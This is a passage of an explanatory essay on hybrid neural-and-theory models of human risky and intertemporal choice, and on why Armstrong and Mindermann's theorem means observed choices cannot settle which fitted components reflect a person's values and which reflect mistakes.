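# Whether interpretable components of hybrid decision models separate preference from error

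## What are hybrid decision models, and why ask whether their parts are values or mistakes?

A hybrid decision model is a model of human choice that combines an explicit theory from psychology or economics with a neural network. The theory supplies a structure, for instance that people multiply the worth of each possible outcome by a weight that depends on its probability. The network learns from data what the theory leaves open, such as the exact shape of that weighting or the cases the theory predicts wrongly. Many of these models have components that a person can read, including a curve for how much an amount of money is worth to someone, a curve for the weight they give a stated probability, a rate at which delay reduces the value of a reward, and a number for how erratic their choices are.

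The components often depart from the textbook model of a rational chooser. Estimated weighting curves bend, so that people act as if a 5% chance were larger than 5%, and estimated delay curves fall steeply at first and then flatten. Each of these shapes could be part of what people want, a mistake, or a sensible shortcut for a mind with limited time and precision. The difference matters to anyone building software that advises people or acts for them, because such software should serve what people want without copying their mistakes.

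### Choice under risk

The standard account of rational choice under risk is expected utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing in the 1940s. A gamble offers outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Each outcome has a utility u(x), its worth to the person, and the gamble's value is the sum

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

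The utility curve may bend, so that if a second 100 dollars adds less utility than the first, the person will turn down fair bets. But probabilities are used unchanged, so doubling the chance of a prize doubles its contribution.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that no utility curve can produce. In the version in *Probability and Risk* (Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2012), most people prefer 1 million dollars for certain to a 98% chance of 5 million. When both probabilities are divided by 100, most people prefer the 0.98% chance of 5 million to the 1% chance of 1 million. The first choice requires the utility of 1 million to exceed 0.98 times the utility of 5 million, and the second requires the opposite. The same review describes two Swiss data sets, one from students and one from a representative sample of adults, in which people stated the certain sum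 they valued as much as a gamble. On average, they sought risk when the best prize was unlikely and avoided it when that prize was fairly or very likely.

A probability weighting function, w(p), captures this directly. It runs from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1 and typically has the shape of an inverted S, above the diagonal for small probabilities and below it for larger ones. In rank-dependent utility, the function applies to cumulative probabilities. Outcomes are ordered from best to worst, and the best receives the weight w(p₁), the next w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on. This avoids a problem in the original prospect theory, published in 1979 by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which transformed each probability separately and could therefore rank a gamble above another that was plainly better.

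Cumulative prospect theory, their 1992 revision, adopts the rank-dependent weights and keeps the reference point of the 1979 theory. Outcomes above that point count as gains and outcomes below it as losses, each side has its own utility and weighting curves, and a loss usually weighs more than a gain of the same size. The best-known formula for the weighting curve, which Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, also use, has one parameter:

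w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 the curve is a straight line. Tversky and Kahneman's own estimate for gains was 0.61.

A ticket that costs 10 dollars and has a 5% chance of paying 100 dollars has an expected value of 5 dollars. With γ = 0.61, w(0.05) is about 0.13, so a person with linear utility (each dollar worth as much as the last) values the ticket at about 13 dollars and buys it. This calculation leaves out loss aversion by treating the 10 dollars as a sure sum to compare with the ticket. The weight given to a probability also depends on the prize's rank. If the same 5% belonged to a middling prize, with a 45% chance of something better, its weight would be w(0.50) − w(0.45), or about 0.025, which is half the stated probability instead of more than double.

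A single price cannot show that the bend is in w. Someone who weighted probabilities correctly but had the utility curve u(x) = x^1.48 would also price the ticket at about 13 dollars. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) makes the general point that such prices reflect both utility and weighting, so researchers need choices over many different gambles to separate the two.

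### Choice over time

Theories of delayed reward have a similar structure. *Theory as data compression* (2026) gives a general form in which the value of a stream of payments is the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by a discount function of the delay t. Exponential discounting uses δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1, so each further month of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting uses 1/(1 + kt), which drops quickly at first and slowly later. Beta-delta discounting leaves an immediate reward at full value and multiplies every later one by βδ^t. A β below 1 represents present bias, an extra reduction that is the same proportion for every delayed reward, however long the delay.

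Suppose a person can have 100 dollars now or 120 dollars in a month, and values any delayed payment at β = 0.8 of its amount, with no other discounting (δ = 1). The 120 dollars are worth 0.8 × 120 = 96 dollars today, so the person takes the 100. If both payments come a year later, β applies to both, making them worth 80 and 96 dollars today, and the person prefers to wait for the 120. Once the year has passed and the 100 dollars are available immediately, the person prefers the 100 again.

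An exponential discounter never reverses their choice in this way. With δ = 0.8 a month, someone would take the 100 dollars today and would also choose the earlier payment if both were a year further away, because the ratio between the two values stays fixed. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 a month behaves like the beta-delta person in both situations and values the later payment at the same 96 dollars. Impatience alone is therefore not inconsistent. The problem in the example is that one person makes two conflicting plans even though their tastes haven't changed.

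### Noise

People do not choose the same way every time, so these models need a rule that turns values into probabilities of choice. The usual one is the logit rule (softmax, in machine learning):

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η[V(A) − V(B)]))

When η is large, the person nearly always picks the option with the higher value, and when η is zero, both options are equally likely. The parameter has several names. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which fits prospect theory to language models' choices, calls it "decisiveness", while other papers use a "temperature", which is usually the inverse of η. The 2024 preprint *Centaur* combines the same rule with hyperbolic discounting to model choices between sooner and later rewards.

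With η = 0.5 per dollar, the person who values the ticket at 13 dollars buys it about 83% of the time. Someone who values it at its true average of 5 dollars but chooses more erratically, with η = 0.1, still buys it about 38% of the time. A single purchase is thus weak evidence for a bent weighting curve. Calling η "noise" does not show that it measures mistakes, or that the curves measure tastes.

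### How theory and network combine

One method uses a theory to set a network's starting point. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) began with BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a theory of risky choice that has no weighting function. In BEAST, a person combines an estimate of each gamble's expected value with a few mental samples. Some samples come from distorted versions of the gamble, including one that treats all outcomes as equally likely and one that emphasizes the worst. When the ticket's outcomes are treated as equally likely, a sample comes up 100 dollars half the time, which can lead someone to buy it.

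Bourgin and colleagues computed BEAST's predictions for about 100,000 artificial choice problems, trained a network to reproduce them, and then lightly fine-tuned the network on a small set of human choices. On data from a 2015 prediction competition, its mean squared error was 0.0053, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST alone and 0.0739 for a network given only the raw problems. The BEAST training helped less as the amount of human data grew, and on a new set of 242,879 human judgments, networks with and without it ended up performing almost equally well. Little in such a network can be interpreted, because the theory is encoded only in thousands of weights. The researchers acknowledge trading some interpretability for accuracy.

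A second method uses the theory's output as an input to a learning algorithm. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2018 competition whose winning entry used BEAST's overall prediction along with features built from its separate mechanisms. The learning algorithm was a large set of decision trees instead of a neural network, so the model is closely related to the hybrid models defined above but does not strictly fit the definition. To predict the next person's choice better than this model did, one would have to average the observed choices of about 24 people. The model has 38 features, too many to interpret one by one, but its predictions correlate with BEAST's at 0.963, so Plonsky and colleagues explain most of them through BEAST's mechanisms. Because these explanations describe BEAST rather than the learned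 model, they are least reliable where the learned part changes the prediction.

The third method yields the components that matter most here. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, kept the formula of a theory and let networks find the curves inside it. In their neural version of prospect theory, one small network plays the part of u(x) and another the part of the weighting function, while the multiplication, the sum and the logit rule stay fixed. They fitted a whole ladder of such models to choices on almost 10,000 problems and counted how often each predicted the majority's choice:

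| Model | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned utility and weighting curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

The learned utility curve closely resembles the one economists had drawn, with each extra dollar adding less utility. The learned weighting curve overweights low and medium probabilities, but far less than earlier applications of prospect theory had suggested. A person with a weighting curve that mild would value the ticket at well below 13 dollars.

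The mixture model contains two utility curves and two weighting curves, one of them a straight line, and additional networks decide how to blend them based on both gambles. It performs almost as well as the unconstrained network and is still readable. But under this model, the weight a person gives to 5% depends on the other options on offer. The curves also mainly describe a population. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture model to individual participants, its average squared error was 0.058, against 0.063 for a conventional prospect theory model.

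### Prediction of human choice in 2026

Those three papers date from 2019 to 2021, and newer models are more accurate. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. In all but one experiment, it predicted new participants' behaviour better than specialised theories, including a prospect theory model. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, matched that accuracy with models of about one billion parameters or fewer when the experiments resembled the training data. Larger models are still clearly more accurate on unfamiliar experiments.

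Behavioural theory still helps predict choices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the competition study, shows that its BEAST-based hybrid predicts risky choice more accurately than neural networks with extensive training data and dozens of behavioural models. In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) point to an assumption shared by the winners of these competitions. BEAST describes people who doubt the stated odds and fall back on experience with similar situations, whereas prospect theory describes people who believe the odds and then weight them. If BEAST's account is closer to the truth, the ticket buyer may only suspect that the "5%" on a ticket does not mean 5%, rather than give a 5% chance a distorted weight.

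In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested language models on data from about 208,000 participants. The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it worse at predicting what people do, and the gap was wider in newer models. Adding a participant's age, education or questionnaire answers hardly improved predictions of that participant's choices. A general-purpose assistant will therefore probably have to estimate a person's γ and β from that person's own decisions.

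### What should the assistant do?

Suppose an assistant has watched a person's choices for a year and estimated γ = 0.61 and β = 0.8. If the two components are values, the assistant should buy the ticket on the person's behalf and take the early payment. If they are mistakes, buying tickets like this one loses the person an average of 5 dollars each, and taking the early payment gives up 20 dollars to avoid a month's wait. Doing what the person would have done isn't neutral, because it treats both components as values.

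Part of the difficulty is that a fitted value such as γ = 0.61 can support three different claims. The weakest is that the component predicts choices, which can be tested on choices the model has not seen. For some purposes, that is enough. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) observes that an engineer may care less about the mechanism behind a decision than about forecasting it well. A shop that stocks lottery tickets, for example, mainly needs to forecast sales.

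A stronger claim is that the component describes a mental process, so that something in the buyer's head inflates 5% to 13%. Accurate prediction does not establish this. Fehr-Duda and Epper note that rank-dependent models do not specify where the weighting comes from. Fear of disappointment or reliance on remembered samples could produce it. Zhu and colleagues found that a small language model trained only on arithmetic yields good predictions of human choices, and they raise the possibility that departures from rational choice are mostly errors of calculation. The same caution applies to the newest models, such as Centaur. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about Centaur as an account of human cognition, and Oh and Gobet say that predicting choices, however well, does not explain the processes behind them.

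The assistant needs to establish that the component deserves respect, meaning that someone acting for this person should go along with it. That depends on what is good for the person or what they are entitled to, so a correct account of the mechanism would not settle it. Suppose the buyer's weighting does come from hope and fear of disappointment. One person may consider a week of hoping well worth the money, while another may see the same feeling as a nuisance to overcome. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) separates behaviour from evaluation in its notation, using one symbol for the discount factor in the agent's behaviour and another for that of whoever evaluates the outcome, so any claim that the two are equal has to be argued for.

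A person's calm plan to wait for the 120 dollars is a poor predictor of what they will do when the 100 dollars are in reach, but it may still be the plan a good assistant should help them carry out. More records of the same person's choices will make the estimates of γ and β more precise, but they won't settle such cases. A theorem about inferring goals from behaviour shows that choices alone cannot determine both what a person values and how well they pursue it.

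## Why can observed choices not settle what a person values?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program infers a reward function, a formal statement of what a person values, from that person's actions. Most such programs assume that the person acts optimally, except perhaps for random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped this assumption and asked how much a program could still infer. They also gave the program a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, which no real observer has, so any remaining uncertainty cannot be due to a lack of data.

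### Planners and reward functions

In this formalism, a person picks an action in each state and then moves to another state with known probabilities. A state can include the whole history so far. The policy π lists what the person does in every state. For the ticket buyer, one state is the offer of a 5% chance of winning 100 dollars at a price of 10 dollars. The possible actions are buying and declining. The person buys, so π(offer) = buy.

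A reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and limits. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if

p(R) = π

and each compatible pair is one decomposition of the behaviour. An assistant needs the R from the right pair, because it hopes to pursue the same ends with better planning.

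The first part of Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This holds because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns π. The second part states that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition. Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial, but together they imply that behaviour rules out no reward function and hardly any planners. Buying the ticket is compatible with loving money, not caring about it, or wanting to be poor.

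Some of these reward functions may still be more plausible than others, but the theorem means that any ranking of them must draw on something besides the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be without a further premise.

### How costly is a wrong guess?

Regret measures the cost. For a given reward function, it is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy the assistant follows. Armstrong and Mindermann give a lower bound for an assistant that knows nothing about R:

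max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the assistant does, under some reward function its policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for an agent whose reward signal may be wrong in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a corrupted signal of this kind.

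The proof pairs each world with a reversed one. In the reversed world, every reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes to match, so the agent sees the same signals in both worlds and acts the same way. If it earns a total of G over t steps in the first world, it earns t − G in the second. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals available in the first world. The agent's regret is M − G in the first world and G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so the regret in at least one of the worlds is at least half of that.

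Suppose buying the ticket loses 5 dollars' worth of value under one reward function and gains 5 dollars' worth under its reverse. An assistant that always declines risks missing the gain, and one that always buys risks the loss. An assistant that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 2.50 dollars under either function, and no other rule has a lower worst-case expected regret.

In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee pointed out that this part was not new and that the paper's real contribution was what it proves about simplicity. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later derives the same bound of one-half, as a share of attainable value, for any sufficiently rich set of candidate reward functions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies a similar argument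 to a record of someone's life. If two possible worlds would produce the same record but call for different actions, then for any procedure that relies on the record alone, the probabilities of acting correctly in each world add up to at most one. The procedure therefore has an error rate of at least one half in one of the worlds, and a longer record of the same kind doesn't change this.

The one-half depends on allowing every reward function, including reversed ones that nobody takes seriously. Suppose the assistant assumes the ticket is worth either 5 dollars to the buyer, which is its average payout, or 13 dollars, as the bent weighting curve implies. Buying then risks a loss of 5 dollars, while declining risks missing a gain of 3 dollars. An assistant that buys with probability 3/8 has an expected regret of just under 2 dollars in either case. Considering fewer reward functions reduces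 the worst-case regret, but the person's choices don't determine which ones to exclude.

### Four decompositions that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate decompositions, which fit the behaviour perfectly and explain nothing. Each starts from the policy itself.

The first pairs an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward function is, with a reward of zero everywhere. This person acts as observed but wants nothing. The second pairs a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever the person would do and 0 to everything else. This person is perfectly rational and wants only to behave as they do. The third pairs an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, with the reward function −R_π. The two reversals cancel, so the behavior is the same,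 but this person always does what they least want.

The same cancellation works for any decomposition, including the one sensible people would accept. Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so if (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R). In the second pair, the person has the opposite values and a planner that reverses their sign before applying p.

Hybrid models have this last ambiguity because replacing V with −V and η with −η in the logit rule leaves every choice probability unchanged. Modellers avoid the problem by requiring η to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they value over what they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a normative assumption, because observation alone cannot supply it.

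### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists usually escape results like Theorem 1 by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates an object. The degenerate decompositions look contrived but are very simple by this measure, so a preference for simplicity would not eliminate them.

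Running p on R generates the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs add only a few instructions to that program, such as "return this whatever the reward" or "give 1 for matching this". Proposition 7 shows that in any programming language where these conversions add at most c bits, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. Proposition 8 shows that a pair and its sign-flipped version also differ in length by at most c bits.

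The paper then tests some obvious fixes. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones does not remove the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy does. The paper sketches a proof that the same is true of the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if planners can read the reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the indifferent planner comes with the simplest possible reward function and the other two pairs have very simple planners. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest could get around this requirement.

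All of this depends on the choice of programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible decomposition is the single character "0" and every other program is enormously long. The simplest decomposition would then be the sensible one, but only because the designer had built that in. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem, and the propositions assume a language in which c is small.

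Even with a small c, the propositions establish only near-ties in complexity, so Proposition 7 is consistent with the sensible decomposition being the simplest of all. A small difference could still matter, because if each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight, a 10-bit difference means odds of about 1,000 to 1. Showing that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs requires Conjecture 9, which states that any decomposition people would find reasonable is well above the minimum complexity. The paper argues for this conjecture but does not prove it.

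There are three arguments that observed choices cannot settle what a person values. First, any reasonable way of separating behaviour into values and biases has to specify how large each bias is in every situation, and these sizes vary in complicated ways. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of rationality vary with culture, personality and the wording of a question, so any particular separation seems to contain information that the behaviour does not. Third, centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple method for inferring values from behaviour.

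These arguments are weaker than the propositions, and the conjecture is plausible but still open. The policy is intricate too, since it already includes what each person pays for chocolate after thinking of each number, so the sensible pair may not be more complex than the policy. If human brains combine something like a reward with something like a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour might compute it from that pair. The degenerate pairs, which all contain the policy, would then be slightly longer. A long and unsuccessful search for a simple method is only modest evidence that none exists. The NIPS referee who questioned the regret result also objected that an earlier draft assumed the complexity claim without justification, but the reply persuaded the referee to raise the paper's score.

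The sign-flipped pair doesn't depend on how simple the sensible decomposition is, because Proposition 8 applies either way. Observing more behaviour can't change the odds between the sensible decomposition and the sign-flipped pair, because they make the same predictions.

Different physical theories can also make the same predictions. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with a single law listing everything that ever happens, or add two changes to a theory that cancel out. The online post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that this causes little trouble because people can use either of two theories that agree on every prediction. With values, the choice between pairs matters because an assistant doesn't use the whole pair. It takes R, discards the planner p and acts on R with a better planner, so two pairs that agree about everything the person will do can lead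 it to opposite actions.

### One formula, two readings

It is tempting to dismiss all this as a puzzle about absurd planners. But the same gap separates two accounts of a hybrid model that economists seriously defend. In such a model, the value of a lottery L is

V(L) = ω₁u(x₁) + ω₂u(x₂) + …

where each ω is the decision weight that the weighting function w gives to an outcome. The person chooses the lottery with the higher V, or does so most of the time under the logit rule.

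On one reading, the reward function is u. The person cares about outcomes, and a rational planner would multiply each utility by its true probability. The actual planner uses ω instead, so the bend in w is an error. On the other reading, the reward function is V, which applies to whole lotteries. The person cares about the shape of a gamble, perhaps because a small chance of a large prize is exciting, and the planner makes no mistakes. On both readings, the person ranks lotteries by V and so makes the same choice from every set of lotteries, with the same probability if there is noise. Observing more choices between lotteries therefore cannot show which reading is correct.

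Theorem 1 guarantees that readings like these exist. An analyst who starts with the exact planner can match it with the reward function V, and one who starts with the planner that distorts probabilities can match it with u. The table applies these two readings to the 10-dollar ticket, using the earlier weight of 0.13 and a utility of one per dollar. It also includes three of the degenerate or reversed decompositions.

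| What the person values | How the person plans | What buying the ticket was | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Treats 5% as 13%, then picks the higher total | A mistake that loses 5 dollars on average | Decline |
| Whole gambles, as ranked by V | Exactly | A good purchase, worth 3 dollars more than its price | Buy |
| Nothing | Acts this way whatever the reward | Neither good nor bad | Anything |
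| Doing whatever they would do anyway | Exactly | Right by definition | Copy the person |
| Losing money | Treats 5% as 13%, then picks the lower total | A lucky accident, since it loses 5 dollars on average | Lose as much as possible |

Few people would seriously consider the last three rows. The real dispute is between the first two, and simplicity does little to settle it. Both programs contain u, w, a sum and an instruction to pick the largest result. They differ in whether w belongs to the planner or the reward function, and moving it from one to the other takes hardly any code.

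The disagreement is about what a reward function may depend on. If people can value only the money they end up with, and the planner must be exact, no utility curve can reproduce Allais's pattern of choices. Observing that pattern therefore shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one. An analyst could conclude either that the planner is biased or that people value something besides final amounts of money.

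The bend in the utility curve u can also be read as either preference or error. Economists usually regard it as a taste, but the model would predict just as well if the reward were linear in dollars and the planner underestimated large sums. In the mixture model of Peterson and colleagues, one of the two weighting curves is straight and the other is bent. The fit would be the same whether the straight curve described the person's accurate moments and the bent curve their lapses, or both curves were tastes that different gambles brought out.

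### The same two readings for present bias

In the earlier example, a person chose between 100 dollars now and 120 dollars in a month, with β = 0.8. On the first reading, the reward function counts each payment in full regardless of when it arrives, and the planner wrongly multiplies any later payment by β. Taking the 100 dollars is then a mistake that costs 20 dollars. On the second reading, at the moment of choice the person values the immediate payment at 100 dollars and the later one at 96, so an exact planner takes the 100 dollars.

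Both readings also predict the reversal, in which the person plans a year ahead to wait but then takes the 100 dollars. On the first reading, this is a lapse, and on the second, it is a change in what the person values. Someone could also argue that the calm plan was the error, because it ignored how much the immediate money would matter when the time came.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show how this becomes awkward over several steps. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. The person multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

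A resolute person joins and exercises anyway. A naive person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. All three have the same reward and discount functions. Skalse and Abate note that once preferences change over time, there is no single answer to which policy is best.

Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who knows a person's exact discount function and which of the three types they are, and has unlimited data from one environment. They prove that in nearly every environment whose episodes end, a second reward function would produce the same behaviour but require a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the person's discounting matches exponential discounting over the first step. With β = 0.8 and no other discounting, the two don't match, because the person reduces a reward one step away by a fifth and the corrected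 planner would not reduce it at all. An assistant that classifies β as an error may therefore still be unable to work out what the person would do without it.

### Why perfect estimates leave the question open

Several different problems are called identifiability, and most of them can be solved. Choices over many gambles can be used to distinguish a curved utility function from a curved probability weighting function. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes neither the choices nor any advice based on the rewards, so not knowing their scale does no harm.

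Potential shaping is harder to remove. It adds to each reward the value of some function Φ in the current state minus its discounted expected value in the next state. If an agent discounts at a constant rate, these additions cancel along any path except for an amount fixed by the starting point, so behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that, for a fixed environment and discount factor, behaviour determines the reward function only up to such additions, however rich the data. Researchers respond by observing people in several environments or by fixing one reward in advance. Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model of people reading serial fiction in which the researchers set the payoff from quitting the story to zero, which determines the other payoffs.

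All these remedies take the planner as given. Suppose unlimited data fixed u and w(p) exactly at every point. The observer would then know V for every lottery and could predict every choice as well as anyone could. The first two rows of the table would still both fit the data, because they have the same u, w and V. They differ in which of these the person would want someone else to respect, and better estimation can't settle that.

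A modelling convention can easily settle this without anyone noticing, as the noise parameter η shows. Rawat and Rust compare economists and computer scientists who use the same logit formula. The economists assume that people have passing reasons for each choice that the observer can't see, and that they always choose what is best given those reasons. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an early method in computer science, treats the same randomness as failure to optimize. When the erratic buyer from earlier pays 10 dollars for a ticket he values at 5, the economists would treat the purchase as right for him that day, while the other method would treat it as a mistake. The two formulas are identical for a single choice, but they can differ over sequences of choices because the economists' version takes future passing reasons into account. Data might therefore favour one formula, but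 by Theorem 1 that formula would still have more than one decomposition.

An estimation program also gives no warning when its assumption about how people make decisions is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that in that case the method still recovers a well-defined reward function, but not necessarily the person's own.

### How do people manage it?

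People routinely infer what others want, and often agree. Someone who watches a friend pull at a door marked "push" concludes that the friend wants to get in and has misread the sign. If the theorem is right, behaviour alone cannot support that conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and argue that people must share prior beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that people do not learn these beliefs from observation.

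This seems right about the door, where hardly anyone would consider a love of pulling as an explanation. It helps less with weighting functions and discount rates, where people's judgements differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational response to Allais's choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Shared priors may exclude the indifferent planner and the person who wants to lose money without deciding between the first two rows of the table.

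An obvious alternative is to ask the buyer. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists direct, reliable statements of preference among the things that could distinguish its two worlds. But in the planner-reward formalism, saying "I wish I hadn't bought that ticket" is one more action, and a planner could produce it for many reasons, so the statement may not be reliable. Treating it as evidence of what the person values may be sensible, but that is also a normative assumption.

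Work from 2025 and 2026 gets around the theorem by adding information or assumptions about the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the reward functions that produced it. They prove that with enough data the network infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows, provided that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. The method also works well on simulated robot tasks, even when the demonstrations are poor. But training requires the true rewards, which a researcher knows when they set the robot's task, whereas nobody has a set of lottery purchases labelled with what the buyers valued.

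*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) instead assumes that the person is still learning and improves over time in one of two specified ways. Under these assumptions, it obtains guarantees for some inference methods and proves that others can have none. Someone who buys lottery tickets for 30 years could be a slow learner or could like lotteries, and assuming that people improve makes the second explanation more likely.

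Theorem 1 concerns only the planner's output, not how the planner produces it. The paper's appendix suggests that examining the planner's internal workings could reveal more, using the example of two poker programs that make the same move for different reasons. A hybrid model appears to allow this kind of examination because its components already have names like "utility" and "probability weighting".

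## Does giving a component a meaningful name settle what it is?

Stuart Armstrong's online post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's inputs and outputs, which is enough to predict what it will do in any situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, meaning the steps from input to output and how its modules connect. Structured white-box knowledge also includes tags for what each module does, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

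No level determines the next. Many algorithms produce the same outputs, if only because a programmer can always add steps that do nothing. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing among them, but it doesn't help with the tags. Someone could erase the tags from a diagram of an agent and put them back with "beliefs" and "preferences" exchanged, and every arrow would still fit. They could also make both modules only pass information along and have the action selector do all the computation, which turns the diagram into the indifferent planner described earlier.

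### Two programs for one poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who must either call Bob's bet or fold. She has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. If his cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites.

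Alice might be running a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards, stores it as P_win, and calls if P_win is above 0.5. Or she might be running one that estimates P_win from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Both programs call, but the first seems to describe someone who expects to win and wants the money, and the second someone who thinks Bob's confidence is real and wants to lose to him.

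More observation might not reveal the motive. *Poker example*, a post that credits the story to Xavier O'Rourke, points out that if Alice wants Bob, she might have played hard earlier in the evening so that his final victory would feel better. Asking her may not help either, since people often have reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. Armstrong and Mindermann, however, expect that people could work out a human Alice's motive by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knows Bob's cards, but only because people bring many normative assumptions to the task.

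The inequality sign in the code shows what Alice wants only if we know what the number being compared stands for, and the variable's name doesn't guarantee that. If a programmer changed P_win to P_lose throughout the second program, it would run exactly as before, but it would seem to describe someone who thinks Bob is bluffing and calls to win his money.

*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* considers what could make such a name trustworthy. It combines the two estimates in one program:

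P_win = a × h₁(Alice's cards, board) + (1 − a) × h₂(Bob's behaviour)

h₁ rises as Alice's hand improves, so it is hard to read as anything but a measure of her hand's strength. We know only that h₂ responds to how confident Bob seems, and his confidence could indicate strong cards or a bluff. The claim that h₂ estimates Alice's chances would be better supported if h₂ learned in the right direction whenever Bob revealed his cards, or if it also rose when her cards improved.

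The same post gives an example of a component that does its job badly. In the word game Codenames, Alice relies on a map of which words Bob associates with each other. The map is wrong, and learning makes it worse. Taken alone, it might be better labelled as the reverse of Bob's associations, which would make Alice seem to be trying to lose. But if the map belongs to a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees him or thinks about him, it is more reasonable to say that she is trying to understand him and failing. The ticket buyer raises the same issue, because calling a bent weighting curve a mistake requires some idea of what the curve was meant to do.

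### Whose algorithm is it?

A hybrid decision model seems to offer all three levels of knowledge. In the neural version of prospect theory built by Peterson and colleagues, anyone can inspect the small network that transforms probabilities, and it already has a label. But the modellers chose that label before they saw any choices, and although fitting the model changed the curves, it could not have changed the components' names.

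The algorithm is also part of the model, and the person need not use it. An analyst who fits such a model can see how it works inside but has only partial, black-box knowledge of the person. Someone whose choices fit the formula might never multiply a utility by a weight, but instead settle on a price and adjust it.

A network that receives only probabilities cannot respond to the size of the prize, so it is safe to call the component a curve over stated probabilities. Calling it a distorted belief, a feeling of hope or a lapse of attention goes further, and the model's predictions would be the same whichever of these names we used.

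### Names written by language models

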